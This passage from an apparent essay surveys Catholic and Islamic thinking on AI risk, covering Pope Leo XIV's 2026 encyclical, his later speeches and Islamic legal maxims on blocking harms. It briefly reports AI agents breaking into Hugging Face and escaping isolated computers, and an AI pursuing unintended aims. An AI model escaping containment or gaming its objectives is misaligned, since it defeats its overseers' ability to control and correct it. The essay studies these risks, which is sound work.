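- Workers have to keep up with the speed of machines (par. 67), and human labour may lose its economic value (par. 68).
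- If people turned finance over entirely to digital technology, they could lose solutions that they now reach by talking to each other (par. 65).

A footnote quotes the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who warned that people might become "helpless slaves" of their know-how, more than of their machines. Kulveit and colleagues feared a permanent loss of influence, whereas the departments are mostly concerned with how dependence affects a person's character, skills and relationships. Their note does not discuss when a handover would become irreversible.

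The departments say that a few powerful companies hold most of the power over the main AI applications, and that no individual can fully oversee the enormous datasets involved. These companies could therefore manipulate public opinion for their own gain without anyone being clearly accountable (par. 53). They might also keep most of the wealth that AI creates (par. 64). AI can now infer how people behave and think from very little information (par. 92), and the departments reject surveillance that exploits people, restricts their freedom or benefits a few at the expense of the many (par. 93). They say believers could be among the victims of such surveillance (par. 90).

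The last relevant passage is about idolatry. The departments think AI could be more seductive than the old idols mocked in Psalm 115, which have mouths but cannot speak, because AI does speak, or seems to (par. 105). People who treat it as something greater than themselves, and share their responsibilities with it, risk making it a substitute for God. They would really be worshipping humanity, which "becomes enslaved to its own work". Ben Sira's golem similarly feared that people would worship his makers.

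Enslavement here means that people gradually hand over their judgement and devotion to a made thing that does not deserve their trust, not that machines have seized power. The departments also refer in brackets to Revelation 13:15, where the image of a beast receives breath and speaks. They use the verse only as a parallel for an image that talks, and do not claim that AI is the beast of the last days.

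### What did the critics find missing?

Alexander Filipović, who teaches social ethics at the University of Vienna, discusses the note in a May 2025 essay also titled *Antiqua et nova*. He praises its broad picture of the human being but objects on philosophical grounds that the Vatican departments separate people from technology too sharply, since people have always needed tools to find out what is true. A relationship with a machine might even help them do so. If he is right, advice not to depend too much on AI is incomplete, because people also need to know which kinds of dependence they could still get out of.

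Filipović has political objections too. He says the note does not address the global regulation of AI, even in the section on war. This is a little harsh, because the departments do repeat the call to prohibit autonomous weapons, and they list international organisations among those who should act (par. 110). But they cite Francis's peace message more than a dozen times and do not repeat his request for a binding treaty. Filipović also asks what anyone should do about the few companies that hold so much power, and how AI could become a public good under democratic control. The departments offer no plan for that. He also finds no account of how ethical principles would become design decisions, which was the original promise of algor-ethics.

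Banchoff, in Commonweal, reads the note as an attempt to temper both hopes and fears about human-level AGI in the foreseeable future, and finds its doubts convincing. However, the departments' denial that a machine could have human intelligence is not a prediction about what it could do. They accept that AI already outdoes people in some specialised fields (par. 9) and call its future capabilities unpredictable (par. 102). The note therefore offers little reassurance to someone who fears a takeover, because that fear is about capabilities.

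Banchoff himself criticizes the departments for paying too little attention to how well AI can imitate a person. They insist that it can only simulate empathy (par. 61) and that nobody should pass it off as a human being (par. 62). He agrees that AI differs from a person, but he expects many people to treat AI systems as companions and trusted friends anyway, and he wants the psychological and social effects regulated. This attachment also matters for control, because people may find it hard to switch off a system they have come to love, even if it only simulates empathy.

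The departments concede that nobody can always foresee the effects of AI. They recommend that individuals, companies, governments and international bodies each respond at their own level as the effects become clearer (par. 110). Waiting is sensible in classrooms and hospitals, where a school or a doctor can drop a harmful tool, but it would be too late to respond to a system that people could no longer correct or stop. Pope Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in May 2025, returned to the subject of AI in his encyclical the next year.

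## What has Pope Leo XIV added?

Pope Leo XIV raised the subject of AI within days of his election in May 2025. He told the cardinals that AI belonged to "another industrial revolution" and that he had taken his name partly in honour of Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* dealt with industrial workers and founded modern Catholic social teaching. Angelus News' *Leo's encyclical on AI is coming* collects his remarks from the following year. He warned priests not to have chatbots write their homilies, and advised a student from Honolulu to use AI so that "if it disappeared tomorrow, you would still know how to think." In his first interview as pope, he complained about "extremely rich people" who invest in AI and ignore the value of human beings. His early worries were mostly that people would gradually hand work over to AI, in the classroom and the pulpit, and that a few people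 would control it.

Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), is mainly about AI. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*. The Vatican published it ten days later. It is nearly 43,000 words long. Leo spends two chapters on the Bible, human dignity and the teaching of earlier popes before he turns to AI in the third.

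### Babel and Jerusalem

Leo contrasts two building projects from the Bible. In Genesis 11, people who share one language build a city and a tower to reach heaven because they want to make a name for themselves. God confuses their language, and they scatter. Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court, returns to Jerusalem and finds its walls in ruins. He organises the inhabitants, and priests, goldsmiths, merchants and ordinary families each repair a stretch, often the one in front of their own house.

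The contrast between the two stories concerns who builds and what they want from what they build. People build something in both, so the contrast gives no reason to give up technology. The tower of Babel never turns on its builders. Like the story of Ben Sira's golem, the Babel story is a warning about what success does to the makers, so it would apply even to an AI that worked perfectly.

The comparison with Jerusalem is harder to apply. Nehemiah's people knew what a wall was for and could see whether it stood, whereas AI companies, by Leo's own account, do not fully understand what they are making. Nehemiah's people also worked under one governor, who carried letters from the Persian king, while the AI companies are rivals in several countries with no such governor.

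### Grown, and poorly understood

In paragraph 98, Leo writes that developers have "cultivated" current AI systems more than "built" them, because they set up a framework in which the system grows rather than designing every detail. He says that what goes on inside these systems remains largely unknown, even to their developers. He adds that anything people say about AI may soon be out of date. He concludes that the world needs more scientific research and more moral and spiritual discernment.

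Leo's description of AI is better than the one in the 2025 Vatican note, which held that AI systems ultimately pursue goals humans gave them. If developers only grow a system, it may end up with aims that nobody chose, as OpenAI's boat-racing program did. The developers may also fail to notice, because they cannot identify those aims by looking inside the system. Two of the five premises of the secular case, about bad aims and weak tests, depend on facts like these. Leo accepts the facts but does not conclude that such a system might resist its makers.

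In paragraph 99, Leo writes that AI systems imitate some functions of human intelligence and often surpass it in speed and computing capacity, which he counts as a benefit. But he says they have no body, experience, joy, pain or moral conscience, and "do not understand what they produce". He describes machine learning as a statistical adjustment to data and feedback, without inner growth.

Paragraphs 98 and 99 are hard to reconcile. If nobody knows how these systems represent things internally, it is hard to see how anyone can be sure that they understand nothing. Leo could reply that he means a kind of understanding that comes from living a human life, and that no discovery about a network's workings could show it to be there. That would make the two paragraphs consistent, but the claim in paragraph 99 would then be useless for predicting what a machine can do.

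### Pace, values and "disarming" AI

Leo denies that AI is a neutral tool that only its users can misuse, a defense that builders of a technology often make (par. 104). In September he told scientists that every technology reflects some understanding of the human person and of the future its makers want. It follows that people may judge a system before anyone has misused it. He also cites paragraph 104 in support of a duty to guide, change and, when necessary, reject applications of AI.

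He also says that a slower pace can be the responsible choice (par. 106), and he wants politics to be "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating" (par. 107). Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for pacing frontier AI development four months later, but he wanted time for safety work to catch up with the machines, while Leo wants communities to have time to take part and ask questions.

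The rest of paragraph 107 is about alignment. Leo says making machines moral is not enough if a few people decide what counts as moral. The owners' moral vision would become an "invisible infrastructure" beneath everyone else's life. He therefore asks for open discussion of the ethical frameworks companies give their systems, and for shared standards of social justice for judging them.

This is a strong argument against concentrated control, and it holds even if engineers solve alignment completely. But like Noreen Herzfeld, Leo asks whose values a machine should follow and does not address whether anyone can make it follow any values reliably. His request for openness is compatible with tight security against takeover. A company could publish the principles it trains into a model and let the public debate them, while keeping the model itself secure.

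His most quoted demand is that the world "disarm" AI (par. 110). He also criticises a "race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets", which he blames on the desire for geopolitical or commercial dominance. A state or company could disarm in the usual sense, by giving up weapons, or in a looser sense, by leaving the race.

In paragraph 126 Leo insists that humanity must never be "replaced or surpassed". He probably means that nothing people make may take over their place or their dignity. He can't mean that no machine may ever outdo people at a task, because in paragraph 99 he has already written that machines often surpass human intelligence in some respects, and he welcomed the results. Although the phrase sounds like a ban on superintelligence when read alone, he leaves open whether a superintelligence that stayed under human direction would take over people's place or dignity.

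### Weapons in chapter five

Leo is most definite about war. He calls it "not permissible" to entrust lethal decisions to AI, and wants the strictest ethical limits on any other military use. He also writes that the theory of just war, which the Church has used for about fifteen centuries to decide when a state may fight, "is now outdated". His reason is that leaders have often used it to justify any war they wanted. He blames arms industry profits for driving conflicts and suspects that some leaders may start wars to distract people from problems at home.

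He cites paragraphs 198 to 200 for the rule that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must stay under effective, informed and responsible human control. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target that a machine has picked is formally in charge, but his control is neither informed nor effective. Armies are likely to lose control this way, by keeping a person in the process without giving him time to think.

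Such a rule puts an army that follows it at a disadvantage, as Daniel Nevins admitted about his own similar ruling. Leo's answer is a ban that binds all sides. The ban would need a way to detect violations, which is difficult when a lawful weapon and an unlawful one may differ only by a software update.

Cyberattacks get less attention. Speaking to the Vatican's academy of sciences in September, Leo referred to paragraphs 183 and 197 when he warned about sophisticated cyber capabilities and autonomous weapons developed or used without adequate safeguards and oversight. His warning fits the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI had lowered the safeguards, although he did not mention the attack.

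### An AI company at the launch

Leo took the unusual step of presenting the encyclical himself, at a Vatican event on 25 May. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies how AI systems work internally, appeared beside him. Geo News' *Pope, urging AI regulation, warns some weapons now beyond human control* (2026) reports that Olah thanked the pope and said companies like his face strong commercial pressure and need outside scrutiny. He said every leading laboratory, including Anthropic, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing." He also said AI's wealth needs to be spread across the world.

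Such an admission from a company's founder supports the premise that competition discourages caution. But Anthropic gave up little, since Olah did not promise to slow down and appearing beside the pope is good publicity. Anthropic later admitted that it had rushed its training exercises that spring, which supports what Olah said.

At the same event, Leo said that some autonomous weapons had advanced "practically beyond any human reach to govern them". The headline described the weapons as "beyond human control", which suggests that operators can no longer control the machines. Leo's words could at least as plausibly mean that laws and governments cannot keep up with the people who build and use such weapons. He gave no example of a weapon that its operators had lost control of.

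### Did he leave out the biggest danger?

Some of the people most worried about AI found the encyclical disappointing. *What the Pope got wrong*, an article in the AI and politics publication Transformer, compares it to an AI ethics paper from 2022, preoccupied with biased algorithms, water use and who owns data. The article criticizes Leo for not discussing AGI or acknowledging the catastrophic risks that leading scientists attach to it. It argues that retraining, which he recommends, might help a few displaced workers but not a whole society whose work machines had taken over. Leo also mentions new taxes and sharing wealth globally, but without specifics, and the article says Olah spoke more clearly about redistribution.

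Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, is more appreciative in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*. He praises paragraph 98 for admitting how little anyone understands these systems and paragraph 107 for demanding brakes, and he hopes the Church will become an ally against reckless companies. But he finds it "bizarre" that such a wide-ranging document has nothing on the existential risk from a misaligned superintelligence. Readers may infer from this omission that the danger is too remote to deserve attention.

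Both critics are right on the central point, that Leo does not discuss a machine that seizes power against its makers' will. Transformer's comparison with the Vatican's 2025 note is less fair. It credits the note with discussing AGI and catastrophic risk, but the note mentions both only briefly and does not examine takeover either. The encyclical's language on pace is also stronger than the note's, and Leo asks for robust laws and independent oversight, which would help against several kinds of danger.

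A reader who commented on the Transformer article defended the omission, arguing that nobody knows whether AI's progress will continue or level off, so a papal warning about what many people consider hyperbole might do harm. The argument has some merit, because an encyclical is meant to last and a failed prediction would embarrass the Church for a long time. But Leo could have said, without predicting anything, what developers owe to everyone else if there is even a modest chance that they will lose control. Catholic moral theology already deals extensively with risks that some people impose on others.

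Häggström suggests that the silence may come from the view, in paragraph 99, that machines only imitate intelligence, which makes it easy to assume that they can never challenge humanity's position. He rejects the paragraph's appeal to statistical adaptation because simple parts can add up to a mind, as atoms do in the brain. He concedes that Leo can consistently answer that people also have immortal souls, as Catholics believe. Häggström thinks this answer is wrong, but he respects it more than some secular critics' claim that AI merely predicts the next word.

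His explanation is plausible, but the text does not confirm it. Like the Vatican departments in 2025, Leo never says that machines are safe because they lack understanding, and in paragraph 99 he grants that they often outperform people. A simpler explanation is that Leo wrote in the tradition of *Rerum Novarum*, in which popes look at what the powerful do to the weak. A danger that comes from the machine itself and threatens owners and workers alike does not obviously fit that tradition.

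The researcher John Clark Levin takes a more hopeful view and reads "disarm" as support for efforts to make AGI safe. Leo uses the word in paragraph 110, long before the passages on weapons, so it probably covers more than drones. Someone who wanted to leave an arms race in AI would also have to slow the work that leads to AGI. But Levin is drawing out a consequence that Leo does not state. When the pope returned to the word in October, he connected it with decisions about life, freedom and force, and with a ban on autonomous weapons, which is broader than weapons alone but narrower than Levin's reading.

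Häggström also repeats a claim, which he credits to Daniel Filan and a writer called Linch, that large parts of the encyclical were very likely generated by an AI system, with Anthropic's Claude the most likely candidate. He considers the evidence overwhelming. People who try to identify machine-written prose sometimes make mistakes, and the habits of a papal document's many drafters and translators could mislead them. The teaching has the same authority either way, because the pope signed it. But if the claim is true, the Vatican used AI for some of its own thinking about delegation, a few months after the pope told priests not to use it for their sermons.

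### Benanti's two conditions

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan, professor of moral philosophy in Rome and adviser to the Vatican on AI, addressed superintelligence before the encyclical. In his essay *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he argues that nobody should build it without sufficient oversight. Before it is built, he writes, there must be a "broad, verified scientific consensus" that people can build advanced AI safely and keep it under control, as well as "clear public consent".

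He also calls it morally unacceptable to build systems that nobody can control, or to delegate too many critical decisions to them. The first concern is takeover and the second is gradual handover, and few religious writers pair the two so clearly. He wants binding international treaties and independent oversight to enforce these limits.

Benanti's conditions reverse the burden of proof that Yuval Cherlow proposed by requiring builders to convince other scientists that their work is safe before they go ahead. This rule suits a danger that may allow no second attempt. But Benanti does not say how many scientists make a consensus or who would verify it, and public consent could mean anything from an opinion poll to a vote in every country. A government that wanted to go ahead could therefore find a panel and a poll that supported its plans.

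The rule might also take effect too late. It applies to superintelligence, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were far short of that. Companies work towards it through many small improvements, and Benanti gives no test for when his conditions start to apply.

Like Leo, Benanti denies that machines have anything like a soul, and he doubts that any algorithm could produce subjective experience. One reader of the essay objected that nobody knows exactly what souls do, so we cannot assume that lacking one limits what a machine might achieve. Benanti's two conditions rest on the danger of losing control, not on any such limit, so an atheist could accept both.

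Benanti's conditions are his own opinion, published in a magazine, and not Church teaching, even though he has advised the Vatican and his essay's title refers to the thinking of the Catholic Church. Leo knew the debate and could have adopted the conditions in the encyclical, but he did not.

### From the encyclical to October

In July The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI* reported that the pope had appealed for international cooperation. He returned to AI several times in late September, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's break-ins had become public over the summer. Most of what he said then could have appeared in the encyclical. On 21 September a priest from the Pontifical Academy for Life read out a short message from Leo to a conference in Rome on AI and peace. Leo asked for systems that serve human dignity and strengthen the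 ties of the human family, according to Antena 3's *Papa Leon cere dezvoltarea unor noi sisteme AI*.

Three days later, in his address *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (2026), Leo XIV listed what AI might do for medicine, food, energy and the study of the universe. He then turned to surveillance, manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons, and the energy and water that AI consumes. Speaking later about heatwaves and floods, he said that people cannot respond "only after disaster has already struck" and must go from emergency response to prevention. He then asked science in general to consider the consequences of its choices from the outset, but he did not apply the principle of prevention to AI specifically. It would apply at least as well to a machine that people could no longer stop. Applying it to AI would have been a real change from the 2025 note, which recommended responding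 to AI's effects as they become clearer.

On 25 September Leo spoke in Paris at UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. Drawing on the encyclical, he said that the future depends on respect for the dignity of every person, whom God created in his own image. This theme runs through Leo XIV's *Viaggio Apostolico in Francia* (2026). Boursorama's *A l'Unesco, le pape appelle à la protection des jeunes* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems can correlate data but cannot answer questions about the meaning of life, and that people cannot live without meaning. He asked governments to protect children and preserve their freedom to think.

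Leo returned to the Tower of Babel at UNESCO. Aleteia's *À l'Unesco, Léon XIV défend la dignité de la vie humaine* (2026) reports that he saw its temptation in globalisation, in neocolonialism, and in science when people treat it as a means to power. This time he contrasted the tower with Pentecost, as Veja's *Em Paris, Papa Leão XIV alerta para os riscos da inteligência artificial* notes. In that story, from the Acts of the Apostles, visitors from many nations each hear the apostles in their own language. This contrast is about nations that understand each other without becoming alike. It involves no building and has less to do with machines than his earlier contrast with Nehemiah's wall.

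On the flight home on 28 September, a journalist asked Leo what the United States and China should do to keep AI from causing a catastrophe. President Trump had called the fear of rogue AI a hoax. According to The Korea Times' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026), Leo answered that people should take the experts' concerns seriously, and that he did not think they were "fake news" spread for financial or other gain. "We can't just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen," he said. He added that he was not in panic mode, slept at night, and was fairly optimistic about finding solutions.

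Here the pope was answering a question about the danger that his critics had found missing from the encyclical. He treated it as a real problem and did not redirect the answer to weapons or jobs. But off-the-cuff remarks to reporters have very little doctrinal weight, and he did not say how likely a catastrophe was or which expert he believed. He could still decide later that the warning was exaggerated.

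### The commission and the October meeting

Leo had set up a Vatican commission on AI in May 2026, the month of the encyclical, to coordinate the Vatican offices that deal with the technology's effects on humanity and the Church. On the plane, he described its job more dramatically, as study and dialogue to prevent AI from destroying humanity or pushing people out of the conversation. The commission has no power over companies or states, but it can advise the pope, keep Vatican offices from contradicting each other, and give outside experts someone to talk to.

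The Pontifical Academy for Life, with the Future of Life Institute, gathered outside experts at the Vatican on 30 October. According to *Ватиканът събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен интелект*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, the first question on the agenda was how to keep real human control over increasingly autonomous systems. Other questions concerned safety, responsibility, and how to turn ethical principles into rules that work, which critics had found missing from the 2025 note.

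Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the meeting that leading developers want to create superhuman machines and admit that succeeding would carry a large chance of killing everyone on Earth. Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the institute, warned that people could lose control of their own creations. He said the Vatican could help steer AI onto a better path through strong moral leadership. Cardinal Michael Czerny, speaking for the commission, said it wanted to hear from scientists, businesses and policymakers, and that its concern was that vulnerable people not be abandoned.

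Leo received the participants and gave them a five-point address. The Vatican's Italian text is titled *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026).

1. The future of AI is not fixed in advance, so people are responsible for guiding, changing or rejecting its uses.
2. Machines are tools and not persons. Giving them rights or legal personality would hide human responsibility and leave victims facing an entity without a face.
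3. People must never delegate certain decisions. Leo mentioned lists of suspects and border databases as well as the use of force.
4. AI must serve the common good, and its benefits must reach those who need them most.
5. The world already knows many of the right principles but lacks institutions that can put them into practice.

He called the fifth point "perhaps" the most urgent. He wants shared standards, independent oversight, and a way for people to examine and challenge decisions about AI and to obtain a remedy for harm. The investigation of the July breach shows why independence matters, since OpenAI could remove non-public information from the outside researchers' report. An international body with legal powers would not have to accept such terms. A remedy for harm would help less against a takeover, because there might be nobody left who could grant one.

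Leo's key statement on control comes under the first point, where he said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. He was speaking of AI in general, without reference to weapons, and a developer could apply this judgement to a model before releasing it. It is close to Benanti's first condition, but Leo ranks the second kind of system below the first, whereas Benanti would forbid it until scientists agreed that it was safe.

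In his most concrete request, again about weapons, Leo urged the states that would meet in Geneva in November to take steps towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, identifies the meeting as a review conference of the UN convention on certain conventional weapons. In August the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross had called it the clearest available path to negotiations on a binding treaty. In November, Shiner (2026), in *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*, interviewed the head of a Catholic AI company for the news site Crux. Speaking as a businessman, not for the pope, he was more optimistic about AI and thought it could become one of history's greatest means of spreading the faith.

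The pope's emphasis changed between May and October, but his position did not. He cited paragraphs of the encyclical for nearly every point of the October address, and his views on machines, weapons and the common good were the same. By October he gave more prominence to the worry that people might build something they could not control. The events of the summer probably contributed to that, though he did not say so. In the encyclical he writes that on very specific questions the Church claims no final opinion and welcomes honest debate among experts, and whether engineers can control a superintelligence is surely a question of that kind. A Catholic who wants to oppose building one can quote the pope on a slower pace, on humanity's place and on power without control, but will have to rely on Russell rather than Leo for the premise that a superintelligence would escape human control.

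## How do Muslim scholars approach machines that may escape control?

Muslim jurists have written much more about how to use AI lawfully than about whether people could lose control of it. One example is the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The academy is a council of jurists that serves the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of 57 mostly Muslim states. Meeting in Doha in May 2025, it ruled that people may develop and use AI by default, on six conditions:

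- Its purpose, funding, use and results are lawful.
- It brings benefit and prevents harm.
- It does not insult beliefs or religious symbols.
- It protects information, rights and freedoms.
- It does not threaten individuals, society or national security.
- People use it honestly and openly, with proper documentation.

The jurists did not mention superintelligence or takeover, though the condition about security might cover both. It could be read to forbid any system that could escape its makers' control, including the agents that broke into Hugging Face a year later, or only systems built to threaten people. The jurists gave no test for choosing between these readings. They also recommended studying whether AI should have legal personality, an idea that Pope Leo has since rejected.

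The academy had also reviewed ICESCO and SDAIA's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026). ICESCO, the Islamic world's organisation for education, science and culture, and SDAIA, the Saudi data authority, launched the charter in September 2024, before its journal publication. The following March, 53 of ICESCO's member countries approved it, which gives it political backing but does not make it a fatwa.

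### A small literature on superintelligence

The general literature on Islam and AI is large. *Preventing AI Deepfake Abuse* (2025) refers to "numerous studies" that assess AI by the aims of Islamic law, and *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023) argues that global ethical standards for AI should draw on more than Western thought. Other work is highly specific. *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* (2026) criticizes most Islamic papers on brain death for relying on outdated clinical criteria. It asks scholarly bodies to set up standing committees with access to AI researchers. Such committees would be at least as useful for judging whether a new AI model is safe.

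Muslim scholars have written much less about machines that surpass human beings. Firdaus, Ghozali and Alghifary (2025), in *Islamic Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence*, searched for works published between 2014 and 2024 and found 19 in English and 12 in Arabic. They judged that only four articles dealt with AI and Islamic philosophy in any depth. Their count leaves out most legal writing and includes works on education and mental health, so it is only a rough guide. There are probably no more than a few dozen works on superintelligence, and very few of them consider how a takeover might happen or what the law should do about it.

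Most scholars ask instead whether superintelligence is possible, or what it would mean for belief. Tengku Sembok (2025), in *The threshold theory of AI*, follows a hypothetical path from today's systems to "God-like AI" and "Cosmic AI", and worries that people who misunderstand these ideas might commit *shirk*, the idolatry of attributing divine qualities to something other than God.

### Stewards who hold a trust

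In the Qur'an (2:30), God tells the angels that he will place a *khalifa* on earth, and they ask why he would put someone there who will do damage and shed blood. The word can mean a successor or a deputy, and early commentators disagreed about whom Adam was supposed to succeed or represent. Modern writers on AI usually take it to mean a steward who looks after God's earth. In another verse (33:72), the heavens, the earth and the mountains are afraid to carry a trust (*amana*). Humanity takes it on and is described as unjust and ignorant. Commentators mostly explain the trust as moral duty, with reward or punishment for how people carry it out.

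On this understanding of the trust, nobody can pass it to a machine. *Conscience after Code* draws this conclusion, arguing that AI "cannot inherit moral authority" and must remain an assistant to human conscience. A gradual handover would therefore be a breach of duty, but it could still happen, since people can neglect a duty for years without noticing.

Islamic law has rules about ordinary trusts, such as goods left with a neighbour for safekeeping. In the Hanafi school, one of the four Sunni schools of law, the keeper may guard the goods himself or have his household do it. If he gives them to an outsider, he must pay for any loss, unless he did so to save them from a fire in his house. By analogy, an official who gave a machine the decisions that the public had entrusted to him would be responsible for the results, except in an emergency. Daniel Nevins left open how to keep such an exception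 from being applied too widely. The Hanafi jurists partly answered this by requiring the keeper to prove that there had been a fire.

AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, also hold people responsible for what AI does. They quote Muhammad's saying that everyone is a shepherd and responsible for his flock, and count developers and executives as shepherds of the billions who use their systems. Under Islamic law, someone who causes harm directly is liable even if his act was lawful in itself, while someone who sets harm in motion is liable only if he did something impermissible and it clearly led to the harm. AbuTaleb and colleagues put AI in neither category, because it has no will and is only a tool. They place liability on the people who design, deploy or use it.

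AbuTaleb and colleagues also reject any comparison with a trained dog or a small child because, they argue, designers can constrain an AI with guardrails and human approval. Their paper appeared in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Safeguards had been lowered in that test, which fits their view that harm usually follows from human choices. But the agents also escaped from supposedly isolated computers, which fits it less well. The case is more like that of an owner who tries and fails to tie up his animal than they allow.

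*The Feasibility and Challenges of Achieving Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Rezaee, Saatchi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that a machine could take humanity's place as steward. A "strong" AI would have consciousness and feelings as well as ability. According to the argument, people master nature because they can think, so a machine that thought better could also master nature and eventually dominate people. Some enthusiasts predict that humans will hope to be accepted as pets in the robots' homes. Opponents of strong AI object that machines dominating people would contradict the Qur'an, in which God makes the earth and the heavens serve humanity.

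Rezaee and colleagues argue that human dignity comes from the spirit that God breathed into Adam, so no technology can remove it. Calculators do sums faster than people, and nobody thinks less of people for that. This is a good argument about human worth, but it has little to do with control, since a person under someone else's control, such as a prisoner, still has dignity. They add that AI serves human purposes however advanced it is, but that is the point in dispute.

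*Answering Divine Love* (2023) concedes that superintelligence will mean people no longer stand out for their knowledge and stewardship, the two traits that premodern Sunni commentators thought set them apart. Drawing on the thirteenth-century mystic Ibn al-Arabi, it proposes a more durable distinction, the human ability to respond to God's love, partly through weakness and need. This idea might console people who had lost control of the earth, but it would not help them keep control.

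### Weighing harm against benefit

Jurists who face a new question often start from the higher aims of the law, the *maqasid*. The five classical aims are to protect religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. AbuTaleb and colleagues judge medical AI by whether it protects life and educational AI by whether it develops the intellect. A takeover by machines would probably threaten all five aims.

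The theologian and jurist al-Ghazali, writing around 1100, considered when a threat to the community could justify killing innocent people. In his example, an enemy army advances behind Muslim captives. If the defenders shoot, they kill innocent people; if they do not, the enemy will overrun the country and kill everyone, including the captives. Al-Ghazali allowed them to shoot because the danger was certain, concerned survival, and threatened the whole community. He would not let the passengers of a sinking boat throw one of their number overboard to save the rest, because a boatload is not the whole community. A machine takeover could meet his conditions about survival and the community, but not the one about certainty. However, he required certainty for killing innocent people, and stopping a company from training a model does far less harm, so it should require less proof.

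A saying of Muhammad forbids both causing harm and returning it, and jurists derived from it the maxim that harm must be removed. The standard example is the story of Samura, who owned a palm tree in someone else's garden and kept disturbing the family when he came to tend it. Muhammad asked him to sell the tree, exchange it or give it away, and when he refused, told the garden's owner to uproot it. Some scholars doubt the report's chain of transmission, but it illustrates well how the maxim works. Ownership does not entitle anyone to keep harming the neighbours, and milder remedies come first. An AI company would be in Samura's position if its system kept breaking into other people's computers, but not yet if its next model might do so.

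The same maxim can support AI. Engels reports in *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Transhumanism in Islamic Thought* that it is used to permit robots that care for elderly or disabled people, because these robots remove a harm.

According to another maxim, averting harm comes before gaining benefit. It is modeled on the verse on wine and gambling (2:219), according to which both bring people some benefit but the sin in them is greater. AbuTaleb and colleagues infer that if an AI system carries a significant risk of harm, people should prevent the harm even if they lose the benefit. For example, a program that improved schooling but might expose children to harmful material would have to wait.

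That rule is stricter than the verse, which compares the amounts of harm and benefit. Izz al-Din ibn Abd al-Salam, a thirteenth-century jurist, let people pursue a benefit if it was greater than the accompanying harm. Almost everyone accepts that advanced AI has some benefits and some risks. Under the strict rule, those risks are enough to reject it, while Izz al-Din's rule requires somebody to estimate how large and how likely they are.

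AbuTaleb and colleagues rank definite harms above speculative benefits. They do not say how to rank a speculative harm, such as a machine takeover, against benefits that have partly arrived. They say that severe consequences need urgent attention and that restraint is necessary where harm is "credible and far-reaching". They never discuss a takeover, but someone who fears one could build an argument on these claims.

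### Blocking the means

*Sadd al-dharai*, blocking the means to a forbidden end, is the legal tool best suited to a danger that has not yet happened. It allows a jurist to forbid something harmless in itself because it leads to something forbidden. Similarly, in the Qur'an (6:108), God tells Muslims not to insult the idols that others worship, in case the worshippers insult God in return.

AbuTaleb and colleagues forbid AI to issue fatwas on its own, though it may help scholars with research or pass on settled rulings. They accept that current systems might avoid serious errors if scholars restricted them enough, but argue that people would get used to taking religious guidance from machines and might gradually stop consulting living scholars. They want to prevent this shift before it does harm, and cite social media, which Muslim scholars began to assess only after its harms had become hard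 to undo.

The same reasoning could justify a ban on building superintelligence. The argument would be that building it is not forbidden in itself, but if it leads to machines that nobody can stop, a jurist may prohibit an earlier step, such as training runs above a certain size, without waiting for a disaster.

Classical jurists knew that this kind of argument could forbid almost anything, and they set limits. Al-Qarafi, who belonged to the Maliki school in the thirteenth century, pointed out that nobody bans the planting of vines because someone might make wine, or shared houses because the residents might commit adultery. Everyone agrees, on the other hand, that people may not dig wells in a public path. Al-Shatibi, a fourteenth-century Maliki, sorted the cases by likelihood:

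| Likelihood of harm | Al-Shatibi's example | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Digging a well behind a house door in the dark | Forbidden |
| Probable | Selling grapes to a winemaker, or weapons to an enemy in wartime | Forbidden |
| Frequent, but not probable | Sales on credit that may disguise interest | Disputed |
| Rare | Digging a well where people seldom fall in | Permitted |

AI's place in this table depends on whether the jurist accepts the premises of the secular case. One who believed Stuart Russell's warning to the Vatican meeting would put superintelligence with the grapes and the weapons, while one who thought a takeover very unlikely would put it with the well that hardly anyone falls into. The table also leaves out the severity of the harm. A well kills one passer-by at a time, so a jurist might reasonably want a lower threshold of probability for something that could kill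 everyone, and he could cite al-Ghazali's concern for the whole community in support.

Schools of Islamic law disagree about whether to ban something because it may lead to harm. Malikis and Hanbalis impose such bans widely. Al-Shafi'i, the founder of another Sunni school, was reluctant to void an outwardly lawful contract over what the parties might intend, and Ibn Hazm, in eleventh-century Spain, rejected all prohibitions based on suspicion. Ibn al-Qayyim, a fourteenth-century Hanbali, accepted these bans but held that something forbidden only as a means becomes lawful when a greater benefit requires it. Under his rule, a ban on superintelligence could end if engineers showed that they could control it, which is close to what Paolo Benanti proposed for Catholics.

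Rezaee and colleagues disagree with people who want to forbid strong AI because it might weaken faith by making the public think that humans can create as God does. They argue that the same reasoning would require Muslims to ban many scientific achievements and fall behind everyone else, so it would be better to educate people. In *AI and Islamic Jurisprudence*, Fazal observes that jurists have historically judged inventions in context instead of simply accepting or rejecting them, but considers AI a different kind of challenge.

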